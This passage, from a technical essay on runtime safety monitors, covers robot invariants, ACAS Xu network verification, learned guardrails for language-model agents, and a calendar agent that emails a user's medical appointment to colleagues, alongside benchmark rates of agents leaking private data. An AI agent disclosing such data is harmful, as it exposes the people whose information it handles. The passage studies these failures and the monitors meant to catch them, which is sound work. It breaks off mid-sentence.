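The whole table came down to ten hazards, and a monitor could treat only four. Five became operating rules for people: an open runway, a low battery, badly checked lights, an absent operator, and a fall while somebody loads or unloads the robot. The tenth hazard, debris on the runway, was a matter for the robot's mechanical design. The four hazards left for the monitor gave these invariants:

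- **SI1:** The robot must not go too fast.
- **SI2:** The operator must always be able to locate the robot.
- **SI3:** The robot must stay out of prohibited zones.
- **SI4:** The robot must not collide with an obstacle, including a lamp.

SI2 is only indirectly related to the hazard behind it, which is that nobody can clear the runway when an aircraft has to make an emergency landing. The original plan was for the robot to drive itself away, but to rely on that, Sterela would have had to certify the navigation, battery, sensors and motors. Masson proposes that the operator fetch the robot instead, which requires knowing where it is. The robot regularly transmits its position, and the analysis assumes that this information is correct, so the operator would lack it only if the radio link failed. The monitor therefore enforces the condition that the robot must not move while the link is down.

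This is easy to check, but it prevents the original hazard only if the operator can reach the robot in time. Masson says that this kind of reformulation has no method and depends on the analyst's expertise. Different analysts could reasonably choose different conditions. LAAS-CNRS's *Case studies*, a project page about the same robot, lists five invariants. One is that the robot must not fall, and another allows it to move without the link, but not far.

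Guiochet warns that HAZOP-UML does not find every hazard, partly because it concentrates on the robot's tasks and its interactions with people. Engineers have to deal with hazards missing from the list, such as electric shocks and sharp edges, by other means.

### Margins, warning states and interventions

SI1 is the simplest invariant to turn into a rule. It requires v < v_max, where v is the robot's speed. A monitor that waits until v reaches v_max acts too late to prevent a violation, so Masson divides the possible speeds into three classes: low, within a margin just below the limit, and at or above the limit, which is the catastrophic state. SMOF assumes that a violation is irreversible, so its models have no transitions out of a catastrophic state.

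Speed changes continuously, so the robot must pass through the margin to get from the low class to the catastrophic one. This makes the margin a warning state, meaning that the next step from it could be catastrophic. Every path from a safe state to a catastrophe crosses at least one warning state, and the monitor has to act there.

Engineers size the margin for the worst case. Suppose the robot can accelerate at 1 m/s², and 0.3 seconds can pass between crossing the threshold and the brakes taking effect. The robot could gain 0.3 m/s in that time, so the margin must be at least 0.3 m/s. The model contains only the three classes and none of these numbers. This keeps it small enough to search, but a model checker therefore cannot detect a margin that is too narrow.

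The monitor can intervene with a safety action, such as braking, which changes the robot's state, or with an interlock, such as a lock on a folded arm, which prevents a change. In the model, an intervention removes some of the possible transitions if its preconditions hold. For example, braking removes the transition to a higher speed class, but only if the robot has just entered the margin. A robot that has been in the margin for a while may already be too close to the limit to brake in time.

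A rule assigns one or more interventions to a warning state, and a strategy is a set of rules that protects one invariant. The only strategy for SI1 is to brake as soon as the speed enters the margin.

### Keeping the robot useful

A SMOF strategy must meet two requirements, which are written in computation tree logic (CTL), a temporal logic that can refer to different possible futures. In CTL, A means "on every future", E means "on at least one future", G means "at all times" and F means "at some time". The safety requirement is AG(¬cata), which means the robot can never reach a catastrophic state.

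A monitor that always keeps the brakes on would satisfy this, and the robot would never measure a lamp. The other requirement, which Masson calls permissiveness, is

AG(EF s), for every non-catastrophic state s.

This means that the robot can still reach s, whatever has happened so far. If the brakes are always on, the robot cannot reach any state in which it is moving, so the formula is false for those states. Like Wayne's requirement about a computer's "off" state, permissiveness is not a property of single traces.

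AG(EF s) is *universal* permissiveness. The weaker *simple* permissiveness is EF s, which requires only that the robot can reach s from its initial state. The two differ when an intervention is irreversible. Suppose only a technician can release the emergency brake. The robot can go anywhere before the brake comes on, so simple permissiveness holds, but it cannot move afterwards, so universal permissiveness fails.

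SMOF requires every harmless state to stay reachable because its model of an invariant does not include the robot's tasks. This requirement is a crude substitute for usefulness, since it can reject a strategy because of a state that the robot never needs. LAAS-CNRS reports that the requirement is often why no solution exists.

### A platform with an arm

A robot from the German company KUKA is a small example we can check by hand. The robot works alongside people in a factory, carrying boxes with an arm mounted on a moving platform. Masson, Machin and colleagues (2016), in *Safety MOnitoring Framework (SMOF)*, report a hazard table with 100 rows of non-zero severity, which yielded 13 invariants. The monitor could handle seven of them. One of these is that the arm must not be extended while the platform is at or above a speed limit.

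With three speed classes and two arm positions, the model has six states. The table shows them with the rules that SMOF found for a monitor that can apply the brakes and lock the arm:

| Platform speed | Arm folded | Arm extended |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Safe | Safe |
| Within the margin | Warning: lock the arm | Warning: brake |
| At or above the limit | Warning: lock the arm | Catastrophic |

In one step, the speed can move up or down by one class and the arm can change position, so all three warning states are one step from the catastrophe. The rule locks the folded arm within the margin, even though the robot is still below the limit, because the arm could otherwise extend in the same step in which the speed reaches the limit. If the arm extended within the margin, the monitor might also start braking too late. With the arm locked, the robot can enter the "margin, extended" state only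 from low speed, when there is still time to brake.

The rules also leave all five harmless states reachable. The robot can fold its arm and then accelerate, and it can use the arm again once it slows to the low speed class, where the lock is off.

If the monitor can brake the robot but cannot lock its arm, it must brake whenever the speed enters the margin, even when the arm is folded. This is safe, but the robot can never travel fast with its arm folded. That state is harmless, so the strategy fails both versions of permissiveness.

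Masson and colleagues' slides reverse the rules, with braking for a folded arm and locking for an extended one. This is probably a mistake, since the lock in their model works only on an arm that is already folded. Under the reversed rules, a robot within the margin with its arm extended could accelerate into the catastrophic state. Masson's thesis has the correct version.

A SMOF strategy specifies which interventions to apply in each warning state. In this example, the options in each of the three states are the brake, the lock, both or neither, which gives 4³ = 64 candidates. SMOF arranges the candidates in a tree, with one warning state at each level and one branch for each combination of interventions, and runs a branch-and-bound search. At each point it calls a model checker, NuSMV, to test whether the branch is worth exploring, and discards the whole branch if not. NuSMV also confirms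 that a finished strategy is safe and permissive.

The search has three versions. If either of the two thorough versions finds nothing, the model has no solution. The third discards more branches, so it is faster but can miss solutions.

### Where the search found no solution

Masson discusses six invariants, four from the Sterela robot and two from the KUKA robot. The search found acceptable strategies for SI1 and SI2 without difficulty, but it found none for the other four until Masson or earlier researchers changed something.

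| Invariant | Problem | Change |
|---|---|---|
| SI3: prohibited zone | After a full stop near the zone, the robot cannot leave | Require only simple permissiveness |
| SI4: collision | Stopping near every obstacle also means stopping near every lamp | Add a sensor and a limit on steering |
| KUKA: extended arm | Braking alone rules out fast travel with the arm folded | Add an arm lock |
| KUKA: tilted box | The monitor can stop the arm from tilting a box, but cannot stop the gripper from picking up a box when it is already tilted | Allow tilting in the storage area, or add a gripper lock |

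For SI3, the change moves some of the work to a person, who has to take the robot to a permitted area and restart it. The invariant about tilted boxes exists because the boxes are open at the top and parts could fall on somebody. The first solution weakened this requirement. The industrial partner said that a fall in the storage area was less dangerous because the parts would not fall far. The gripper lock made this concession unnecessary, but it is an extra mechanism that has to be highly reliable.

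SI4 needed the most work because the robot does its job in a warning state. Normally a robot should leave a warning state as soon as possible, but this one has to pass beside the lamps. Its two laser scanners were near the ground and could not tell a lamp from a person. Masson describes a third scanner, higher on the arm that holds the light sensor. If a lower scanner detects something and the higher one does not, the obstacle is low enough to pass under the sensor. The monitor stops the robot for tall obstacles. For low ones on the sensor's side, it only prevents the robot from steering towards them. Sterela's engineers had to be able to build this steering limit reliably, and agreeing on it took several rounds of discussion.

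A first model of SI4 treated the obstacle as a single point and had 16 warning states. But the robot can meet several obstacles at once, and real obstacles have width, so a more realistic model divided the robot's surroundings into five zones and had 94 warning states. With two interventions, there are 4⁹⁴ candidate strategies, or about 4 × 10⁵⁶. A thorough search did not finish in a realistic time, and the fast one took 4 minutes and found nothing. Masson then wrote out rules based on the simpler model, and NuSMV confirmed that they were safe and universally permissive in the larger one. Checking a strategy is much easier than finding one, so a model too big to search can still be used to check strategies.

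The confirmation depends on what the model leaves out. Contact counts as catastrophic only if the robot is moving, so SI4 in the model is weaker than "The robot must not collide with an obstacle." The model also assumes that low obstacles stay still. Sterela calculated the stopping distance for pedestrians moving at up to 5 km/h, because an operating rule keeps vehicles off the runway. Somebody lying beside the lamps might count as a low obstacle, and the rules do not account for that person getting up. This may be unlikely on a closed runway, but Masson opens the thesis with a 2016 accident in which a security robot at a Silicon Valley shopping centre drove into a toddler who had fallen over, because it could not detect the child.

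When a search failed, SMOF reported only that there was no solution, which made it difficult to find out why. Masson wrote a tool that identifies which states a strategy makes unreachable and which interventions are responsible. Another tool lets engineers specify the states the robot needs for its tasks, instead of requiring all harmless states to stay reachable. If the KUKA robot never needs to travel fast, for example, the strategy that uses only the brakes may be good enough. Masson, Guiochet and colleagues (2018) found in *Tuning permissiveness of active safety monitors for autonomous systems* that this makes more strategies available. But the robot's usefulness then depends on a list of tasks, which can be incomplete, just as a list of hazards can.

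### Conflicts between rules

SMOF searches for a strategy for one invariant at a time, so two strategies that work separately may not work together. In Masson's example, one rule makes a car brake when it is too close to the car in front, and another makes it speed up when the car behind is too close. In dense traffic, both could apply at once.

To check for conflicts, Masson combines the separate models into one. The models may describe the same quantity differently. For example, SI1 divides speed into low, marginal and excessive, while SI4 divides it only into stopped and moving. The combined model therefore uses four classes: stopped, low but moving, marginal, and excessive. If the strategy for one invariant triggers an intervention, the intervention takes effect in every part of the model that includes it.

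The user then lists pairs of interventions that must never be active together, such as braking and accelerating. For each pair i and j, NuSMV checks AG ¬(i ∧ j). It also checks permissiveness again, because an intervention for one invariant might block a state that another strategy had left reachable. The four Sterela strategies passed. The model checker can detect obvious contradictions by itself, such as raising and lowering the same variable, but it checks subtler ones only if the user listed them.

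A conflict can also reveal that a strategy satisfies an invariant in a way nobody wants. When Masson looked for new interventions for the tilted-box invariant, one resulting strategy was to open the gripper and drop the box. This satisfies the invariant, which applies only to boxes in the gripper. Masson notes that the check for conflicts would catch this strategy because another invariant forbids dropping a box. If nobody had written that other invariant, the strategy would have passed the check.

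### An independent safety system for nuclear inspection

*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) applies the same basic design to a robot for inspecting nuclear sites. Ordinary navigation software drives the robot, and a separate safety system can override it. SMOF computes a monitor's rules, while Benjumea and colleagues wrote one rule by hand and focused on verifying the programs that carry it out.

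The robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 cm. A small program receives the laser scanner's readings and requests a stop if the nearest obstacle is within that distance. Another program passes on the navigation software's speed commands, but replaces them with zero when it receives a stop request. The researchers modelled this second program in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and proved that it always gives priority to the stop request.

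The property checked for the first program, G(too_close → F stopped), is much weaker than the rule. It means that whenever the program registers that the robot is too close, it will eventually register that the robot has stopped. The model checker could not handle explicit times, so "immediately" became "eventually". This turned a safety property into a liveness property, which a robot can satisfy even if it stops only after hitting the wall.

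The property also concerns the program's beliefs rather than the robot's motion. The program adds the belief "stopped" right after it sends the stop command, without measuring the speed. In the code printed in the paper for this check, the simulated environment sometimes supplies the belief "stopped" but never "too close". If the full version is the same, the property is true only because its condition never arises.

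Neither proof covers permissiveness, so a safety system that always requested a stop would pass both. The 5 cm threshold also needs the kind of worst-case calculation that SMOF uses for its margins. If the brakes decelerate the robot at 1 m/s², 5 cm is enough to stop in only at speeds below about 0.32 m/s, even if the system reacts instantly.

The tests provide better evidence about the actual robot. In a simulated nuclear store, the navigation software often took the robot too close to walls. The researchers adjusted the software, but the safety system still had to intervene several times. In a laboratory, they moved cones and barrels into unexpected places, sometimes while the robot was driving. The robot stopped every time it detected one within the threshold. The paper does not give the number of trials, so we can't estimate how often the system might fail.

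Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and call the work a proof of concept. The safety system shares a computer and a laser scanner with the navigation software, so one fault could disable both, although they intend to separate the two. The verification does not cover wrong sensor readings, delayed messages or faulty motors. Wrong readings are a particular problem when a neural network interprets the sensor data. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) surveys monitors designed for that case.

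Stopping may not be safe either, if the robot is in a hazardous place. Benjumea and colleagues would like a later version to drive back to a door, following a route stored in a separate, verified module. Masson rejected a similar idea for the airfield because the robot would need reliable navigation, sensors, motors and battery power to leave the runway. An operator can walk out and fetch a robot that stops at an airport, but nuclear sites often use robots to keep people out.

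## Aircraft collision avoidance and conversation guardrails: staying inside a safe region

A safe region is a set of states from which some available action keeps the system out of failure at every later time. For the robot driving towards a wall, the region is d ≥ v²/2b and the action is to brake. Other actions may take the system out of the region, so it is not necessarily an inductive invariant, which must hold after every step the system can take. It becomes one when a controller, or a monitor that overrides the controller, always chooses an action that keeps the system inside the region.

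When the safe region has no simple formula, engineers can compute it by backward reachability. They start with every state that is not a failure, then repeatedly remove the states from which every action leads to failure or to a state already removed. They stop when there are no more states to remove.

Suppose a robot moves in one-second steps. In each step it can raise or lower its speed by 1 m/s or keep it the same, and it then travels at the new speed for that second. It may touch the wall but not run into it.

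- The first round removes the state "0 m from the wall at 2 m/s", because even a braking robot would move another metre.
- The second round removes "2 m away at 3 m/s". Braking leads to the state above, and the other two actions lead straight into the wall.
- "3 m away at 3 m/s" stays. The robot can slow to 2 m/s, then 1 m/s, then stop, and it covers exactly 3 m.

If other objects also move, such as a second aircraft, an action is safe only if it keeps the system in the safe region whatever they do. The calculation then removes every state from which those objects can force a failure. The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of quantities tracked. A grid with 100 values for each of five quantities has ten billion cells.

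### Neural networks that tell an aircraft when to turn

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. When another aircraft (the intruder) comes near, it advises its own aircraft whether to turn. Its designers worked out the advice in advance and stored it in a table of more than 2 GB, which may be too large for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 MB. The findings below apply only to these networks, which were an early prototype.

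Each network receives five numbers: the distance ρ and direction θ to the intruder, the intruder's heading ψ relative to the aircraft's own, and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advice and τ, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, determine which network runs. The network scores five possible pieces of advice, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. The five are "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn at 1.5° per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3° per second.

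The failure mode in aircraft collision avoidance is a near mid-air collision. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) defines this as a horizontal distance below 500 ft with no vertical separation, so the invariant is □¬(ρ < 500 ∧ τ = 0).

Most research on these networks has checked something else. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote ten properties that relate a network's inputs to its outputs. According to one of them, if the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". With angles in radians and speeds in feet per second, the property is:

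*If 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, own speed ≥ 980 and intruder speed ≥ 960, then "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.*

Another property covers an intruder that is behind the aircraft, flying the same way, and at a very different altitude. If the previous advice was "weak left", the network must either repeat it or advise "clear of conflict":

*If 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760, −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π, −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1 and both speeds are between 600 and 1,200, then "weak left" or "clear of conflict" has the lowest score.*

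### How a solver proves a property of a network

The solver, also called Reluplex, searches for an input that violates the property. Each network contains 300 ReLUs, units that output a weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. If we knew which ReLUs output zero, the rest of the network would be linear arithmetic, and a standard method, the simplex algorithm, could determine whether a violating input exists.

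Suppose a toy network with two ReLUs computes y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), and we want to prove that y ≤ 2 whenever −1 ≤ x ≤ 2. A violation would need y > 2. If x ≥ 0, only the first ReLU contributes, so y = x, which is at most 2. If x < 0, only the second contributes, so y = −x, which is at most 1. Neither case allows a violation, so the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range.

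With 300 ReLUs there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of "on" and "off", or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, but Reluplex avoids checking nearly all of them. It starts its search with some ReLU equations allowed to be wrong, and repairs them one at a time. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only after five attempts to repair the same ReLU. It also tracks how large or small each sum can be, because a ReLU whose sum must be positive needs no split. Splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest.

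The head-on property held for all 42 networks on which Katz and colleagues tested it. The proofs took just under eight hours in total and about 52,000 splits. For the "weak left" property, the solver found a counterexample in which the network disagreed with the original table. The researchers planned to retrain that network.

A third property turned out to be a poor requirement. It required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is slow and far away, and 35 of the 36 networks violated it. The researchers accepted this because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice. Some checks ran out of time. Reluplex also uses rounded arithmetic for speed, with safeguards to keep the errors small, so its answers are not proofs in the strictest sense.

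### Do the properties keep the aircraft apart?

The head-on property does little to prevent collisions, even though every network satisfied it. Aircraft that meet its conditions approach each other at 1,940 ft/s or more. If they are at the same altitude and 1,800 ft apart, they will be within 500 ft in about two-thirds of a second, and a strong turn changes the heading by only 2° in that time. These states are outside the safe region whatever the network advises. The property is a sensible test of whether the network learned the table, but to prevent the collision, the network must give good advice much earlier.

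Another limitation is that each of the ten properties covers only a single call to a network. None describes how the aircraft responds or what the network will advise a second later. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to verify that following the advice avoids collisions.

Bak and Tran studied that question under assumptions that favour the system. The intruder flies straight at a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows all advice exactly and at once. Real conditions are harder, so the system should at least be safe under these.

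They worked backwards from the collisions, which they divided into 1,267,200 groups by position, speed, heading, previous advice and vertical motion. For each group, the method has three steps:

1. Compute every state the two aircraft could have been in one second earlier.
2. Round these states to a grid and run the networks on the grid points. Keep the states in which the networks would have given the advice that leads to the collision.
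3. Repeat from the states that remain. Stop when there are none left, or when the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft apart, where the system is not yet active.

The networks fix the action in each state, so this calculation finds the states from which they cause a collision, including states where a better action was available. Rounding leaves a finite number of inputs to try, so the method doesn't need to analyze a network's internals, and it works for networks of any size or type.

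If no chain of states reaches a starting point, the system with rounded inputs is safe. If one does, Bak and Tran replay it without rounding. If the replay is safe, they make the grid finer and try again.

The search usually found collisions in less than a minute, including without rounding. In one case, a slow aircraft collides with the intruder even though it starts to turn as soon as the intruder comes within range. In another, the intruder approaches from behind and the aircraft is already moving out of its path, but the system turns it back into that path. In a third, which lasts 159 seconds, the advice switches from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the collision, as the angle to the intruder passes from −π to π. Both angles represent the same direction, but the network receives two very different numbers.

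These collisions were avoidable. Even at 100 ft/s, an aircraft has more than 45 seconds before the fastest intruder can arrive from 60,760 ft away, which is enough time to get thousands of feet away from the intruder's straight path. The encounters therefore began inside the safe region, and the aircraft left it by following the networks' advice.

Bak and Tran did prove that the system with rounded inputs has no collisions under narrower conditions, when the aircraft flies at 1,000–1,200 ft/s. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. To rely on it, an operator would have to round the inputs in flight too, which would turn the networks back into something like a large table. The proof also checks for collisions only once a second. In a head-on encounter at top speed, the aircraft are within 500 ft of each other for about 0.4 seconds, so a near mid-air collision could fall between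 two checks. The guarantee fails at slightly lower speeds, since the search found a collision at 964 ft/s.

Random testing rarely finds such cases. Developers had tested the original system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, so Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of that size. When the aircraft started at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 collisions on average. When they started at different altitudes, all 100 batches together contained about seven, none with the aircraft flying faster than 343 ft/s. Developers often judge collision avoidance systems by counting near mid-air collisions with and without the system. A system can do well on this comparison and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened, as this one did when it turned the aircraft back into the intruder's path.

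The ten properties together do not imply the invariant. Proving it would require an inductive invariant that the network's advice preserves, and the proof would have to cover the network and the equations of motion together.

### Network verification in 2025 and 2026

Solvers have become much faster since 2017, and they compete every year on a shared set of problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 16 main benchmarks, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks. Applying the ten ACAS Xu properties to the various networks gives 186 problems, some of which originally took days or never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per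 problem, proving 139 and finding violations of the other 47. One of the three, Vibecheck, came second overall. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code.

Larger networks are still hard to verify. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, while the largest network in the competition has 138 million. For image classifiers, the usual property is that a tiny change to every pixel cannot change the label. On a benchmark of classifiers trained to resist such changes, the best tool solved 63% of the problems, which deliberately included some very difficult ones. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one wrong answer or reported a violation without a valid example. The organisers would like to require proofs that other software can check, but regard this as a longer-term goal.

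One benchmark comes close to what the aircraft analysis needed. Each problem combines a controller, the equations of motion and a small network that marks out a region. The solver must show that the region contains no failures and that the system never leaves it. Three tools solved all 12 problems, finding proofs for six and violations for the other six. The systems have only two to six state variables, and the networks have at most about 4,000 parameters. At that size, solvers can now prove invariants of a whole system that includes a neural network, provided someone has written down the system's equations of motion.

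### A guardrail that recovers instead of refusing

All of this assumes that the state is available as a few reliable numbers. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, observe that traditional safety monitors work well when engineers can measure the state and formalise the hazards. They work less well when a neural network has to estimate the state, for example by finding the runway in a camera image during landing, because there may be no other source to check the estimate against. An AI agent built on a language model has a similar problem, because its information about the world may be the text of a web page.

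Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, apply the idea of a safe region to such agents. Most guardrails for language models classify outputs as safe or unsafe and block the unsafe ones. The researchers object that doing nothing can also cause harm. If an agent is steering a car towards an obstacle at high speed and the guardrail blocks its next command, the car crashes. The researchers also want guardrails to learn from outcomes such as a collision or an overdrawn account, instead of from labels on text.

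Their safe set consists of estimated states. An estimate z summarises the agent's recent observations and actions, and a function D converts it into a state of the world. If F is the set of failures, the safe set is

Ω = {z₀ : some policy keeps D(z_t) out of F for all t ≥ 0},

where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. This is the usual definition of a safe region, except that D(z) is a guess. The same text can describe several different situations, some safe and some not. The researchers note that a cautious version would require every situation compatible with z to be outside F, but for simplicity they work with a single estimate.

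They then replace the yes-or-no question with a distance. Let ℓ(s) be the margin between state s and failure, such as the distance from the car to the nearest obstacle. The value of a state is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the agent acts as well as possible from then on:

V(z₀) = max over policies of (min over t ≥ 0 of ℓ(s_t)).

If the best available steering brings the car no closer than 0.4 m to an obstacle, V is 0.4 and the state is safe. If the car will hit something whatever the agent does, V is negative. Ignoring chance, V(z) is the maximum over all actions of min{ℓ(next state), V(next estimate)}. This is backward reachability with distances instead of the labels "keep" and "remove".

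Nobody can list every possible text, so the researchers estimate the values by reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned a small language model, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, in simulators that give the true margin after each action. The resulting guardrail, ReGuard, estimates the value of each action the agent proposes. It allows the action if the value is positive and otherwise replaces it with the action it estimates to be safest. ReGuard doesn't need access to the agent's internals, so developers can use the same guardrail with different agents.

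Training also changes the definition slightly. Standard learning algorithms need a discount factor γ below 1, which mixes the next margin into the value:

Q = (1 − γ)ℓ + γ min{ℓ, best next Q}.

If the next margin is 10 and the best that can follow is −0.5, the true value is −0.5. With γ = 0.95, the formula gives 0.5 − 0.475 = 0.025, which is positive, so the guardrail would allow an action that makes failure unavoidable. The error disappears as γ approaches 1.

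### What the experiments found

In the main test, a car had to get past obstacles. Each model received a text description of the scene and chose whether to steer left, steer right or go straight. One comparison guardrail received the true position instead of text.

| Driver | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail with the true position | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
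| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

Training on consequences helped a small model do much better than large general-purpose ones, though GPT-5 is now more than a year old and the researchers gave it little time to reason. Working from text instead of the true position raised ReGuard's failure rate by about six percentage points. The guardrail with the true position still failed 13.2% of the time, either because some runs were impossible to save from the start or because its training was imperfect.

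ReGuard overestimates its ability to recover, which is a worse error for a safety mechanism than underestimating it. It wrongly flagged only 1% of the actions from which recovery was possible, but it missed 44% of the actions after which its own recovery failed.

Pandya and colleagues also used ReGuard to protect three other language models in a driving simulation. They compared it with Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, which they retrained to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. The retrained classifier had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it refused an action, which cannot happen in a real car. It did not help the models reach the goal more often. Adding a good recovery policy made little difference because the classifier raised the alarm too late for the policy to work. A monitor that checks whether d > 0 for the robot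 and the wall also raises the alarm too late. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three models.

The shopping test is less convincing. An agent has to get a shopping cart below a $50 budget before checkout, and in the paper's example it can remove at most five items. ReGuard and GPT-4o, which had no special training, each succeeded with seven of eight carts. The untrained version of ReGuard's model succeeded with five, but a difference of two carts could easily be chance. This problem also doesn't need a learned safe set. If the agent can still remove k items, the state is safe exactly when the cart total minus the k highest prices is at most $50. A short program can check this and choose what to remove.

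In the last test, ReGuard advised a simulated driver, played by another language model, and intervened when the driver was about to do something dangerous. The driver's failure rate fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. With a driver who responded only to urgent advice, ReGuard stressed the danger and put the recommended action in capitals, and the failure rate fell from 67.8% to 57.1%. The researchers supplied the correct steering action in these tests, so the results measure how well ReGuard could persuade the driver, not whether it could choose the right action. They did not test it with people.

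### Conversations that drift

Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, extend the approach to conversations. They point out that a conversation can go wrong gradually even if every reply looks acceptable. A tutoring system may start with good explanations but drift towards material that is too advanced. A mental-health assistant told to recommend professional help when there is a risk of self-harm may fail to do so if the signs build up over several turns. A filter that judges one reply at a time can miss both problems.

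The Grounded Observer treats a conversation as a trajectory that must stay within a permitted region. One model drafts each reply, and an observer compares the draft and the course of the conversation with a set of written constraints. The observer can block the reply, ask for a new one or steer the conversation elsewhere. Developers can change the constraints without retraining the model that writes the replies. The researchers behind it have used versions of the system for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming difficult situations in schools. They report that its interventions reduced drift in all three.

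A conversation can be inside the permitted region and still be unsafe, because there may be no reply that keeps it there. The assistant can always comply with "The assistant never gives medical advice", because that condition only concerns its own words. It may be unable to maintain "The person does not become more distressed", which also depends on the person and on everything else that happens that day. To identify the states from which it can, we would need to know how people respond to each possible reply, and nobody has equations that predict this.

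### Why use an estimate?

In the aircraft analysis, the state consists of measured quantities and equations describe the motion. The result can still be wrong about the real world if an assumption fails, for example if the intruder turns, but Bak and Tran list their assumptions, so an engineer can examine each one. In ReGuard, a trained network outputs the boundary of the safe set, and we know how accurate it is only from tests in the simulators where it was trained. Solvers can't currently prove that the boundary is correct, because ReGuard's language model has more than seven times as many parameters as the largest network in the 2026 competition, and a proof would also need a formal description of how the world responds to text. So "the agent stays in the safe region" becomes a claim about how often it does so under test conditions. Some monitors for tool-using agents make this explicit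 by reporting a probability.

Ramnauth and colleagues accept that they cannot offer an absolute guarantee, because the observer has to estimate the state of a conversation and social norms are hard to turn into precise criteria. They argue that the alternatives don't offer one either. Training makes bad replies less likely but cannot rule them out, prompts cannot enforce the behaviour they describe, and filters recognise only the categories in their training data. A separate observer at least puts the constraints in one place, where people can read, change and audit them. The researchers also note that 66% of respondents in one large international survey were willing to use generative AI for things like personal advice and relationship counselling.

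Pandya and colleagues argue that an agent in the middle of a task needs a better option than stopping, and that a guardrail can learn one only from the consequences of actions. Their driving results support this argument where a realistic simulator exists. They acknowledge that many agent tasks lack one, and that each guardrail is tied to the definition of failure used in its training. If a shopper's budget changes from a limit on one cart to a limit on the month's spending, a programmer can edit the exact rule in a minute, but ReGuard would need retraining.

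## A calendar assistant: limits on where data may flow

An office agent works mostly with text, which is hard to reduce to a few reliable numbers. But some facts about the text are exact, such as which calendar entry it came from and who attends that event. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) build safety conditions from facts like these in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*.

The example is an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. It has three tools: one lists events with all their details, one changes an event, and one sends email. The user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, from 12 to 1 p.m. the next day, which clashes with a work meeting with Bob. The agent offers to move the meeting to 3 p.m. and the user agrees. The agent then emails colleagues about the change and reveals the appointment, because the model included details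 it had read in the calendar. Nobody attacked the system, and every tool worked properly.

Other agents make the same kind of mistake. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 agents on 117 everyday tasks, such as sending a colleague a list of office supplies that was stored alongside personal items. On average, the agents disclosed something inappropriate in 67.9% of the tasks. The rate was 13.7% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 98.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, although both included the required information in over 80% of the tasks. The researchers had searched for tasks on which other models leaked, so the figures rank the agents but don't estimate how often they leak in ordinary use. *ToolPrivacyBench* (2026) found that agents over-disclose mainly in tickets, comments, notes and handoffs, where they retell what they have read. An email about a rescheduled meeting is similar.

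### From stakeholders to specifications

Doshi and colleagues adapt STPA to agents. They list the people the agent affects and what each of them values, turn each value into a possible loss, and look for behaviour that could cause it. The table follows two stakeholders through to the specifications. (The paper spells out only the first hazard. The second is the matching one for attendees.)

| | The user | Other attendees |
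|---|---|---|
| Value | Privacy | Timely communication |
| Loss | Private information leaks | News of a change arrives late |
| Hazard | An email contains private information | An event has changed and an attendee doesn't know |
| Requirement | Notifications contain only the event's essential details, and nothing private unless the user authorises it | The agent promptly tells all other attendees about each change |
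| Specification | An event's details are private to people who do not attend it. Anything derived from private data is at least as private. No email contains data that is private to its recipient. | Straight after each update, the agent sends every attendee one email |

The privacy requirement depends on what counts as "essential" and "private". The specification replaces these judgments with the list of attendees, which a program can look up. Bob is not on the list for the medical appointment, so the program can treat its title as private from him without knowing what the title means.

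The translation leaves a gap because the specification restricts only emails. The agent could use the tool that changes events to write "moved because of STD treatment" in the description of Bob's meeting. Bob would see this in most calendars, yet the agent would not have broken the rule. The condition should apply to every tool whose results other people can read.

The notification specification concerns the order of actions, which a program can check from a list of tool calls and recipients. The privacy specification concerns information flow, so to check it the program also has to know where the text of each email came from. The sentence "There is a budget review at noon" is harmless if it comes from an event that Bob attends, but not if it comes from one that he doesn't.

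### A deadline for "promptly"

Without the word "promptly", the notification requirement is only that every attendee eventually hears about each change. Like sending the itinerary in the Paris example, this is a liveness property, so no finite log can show a violation. Clarkson and Schneider (2009) note in *Hyperproperties* that a limit on the longest response time in each run is instead a safety property.

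Suppose the limit is 60 seconds. Let *pending* be the set of attendees who have not yet had an email about the latest change, and let *t* be the number of seconds since that change. The requirement becomes the invariant

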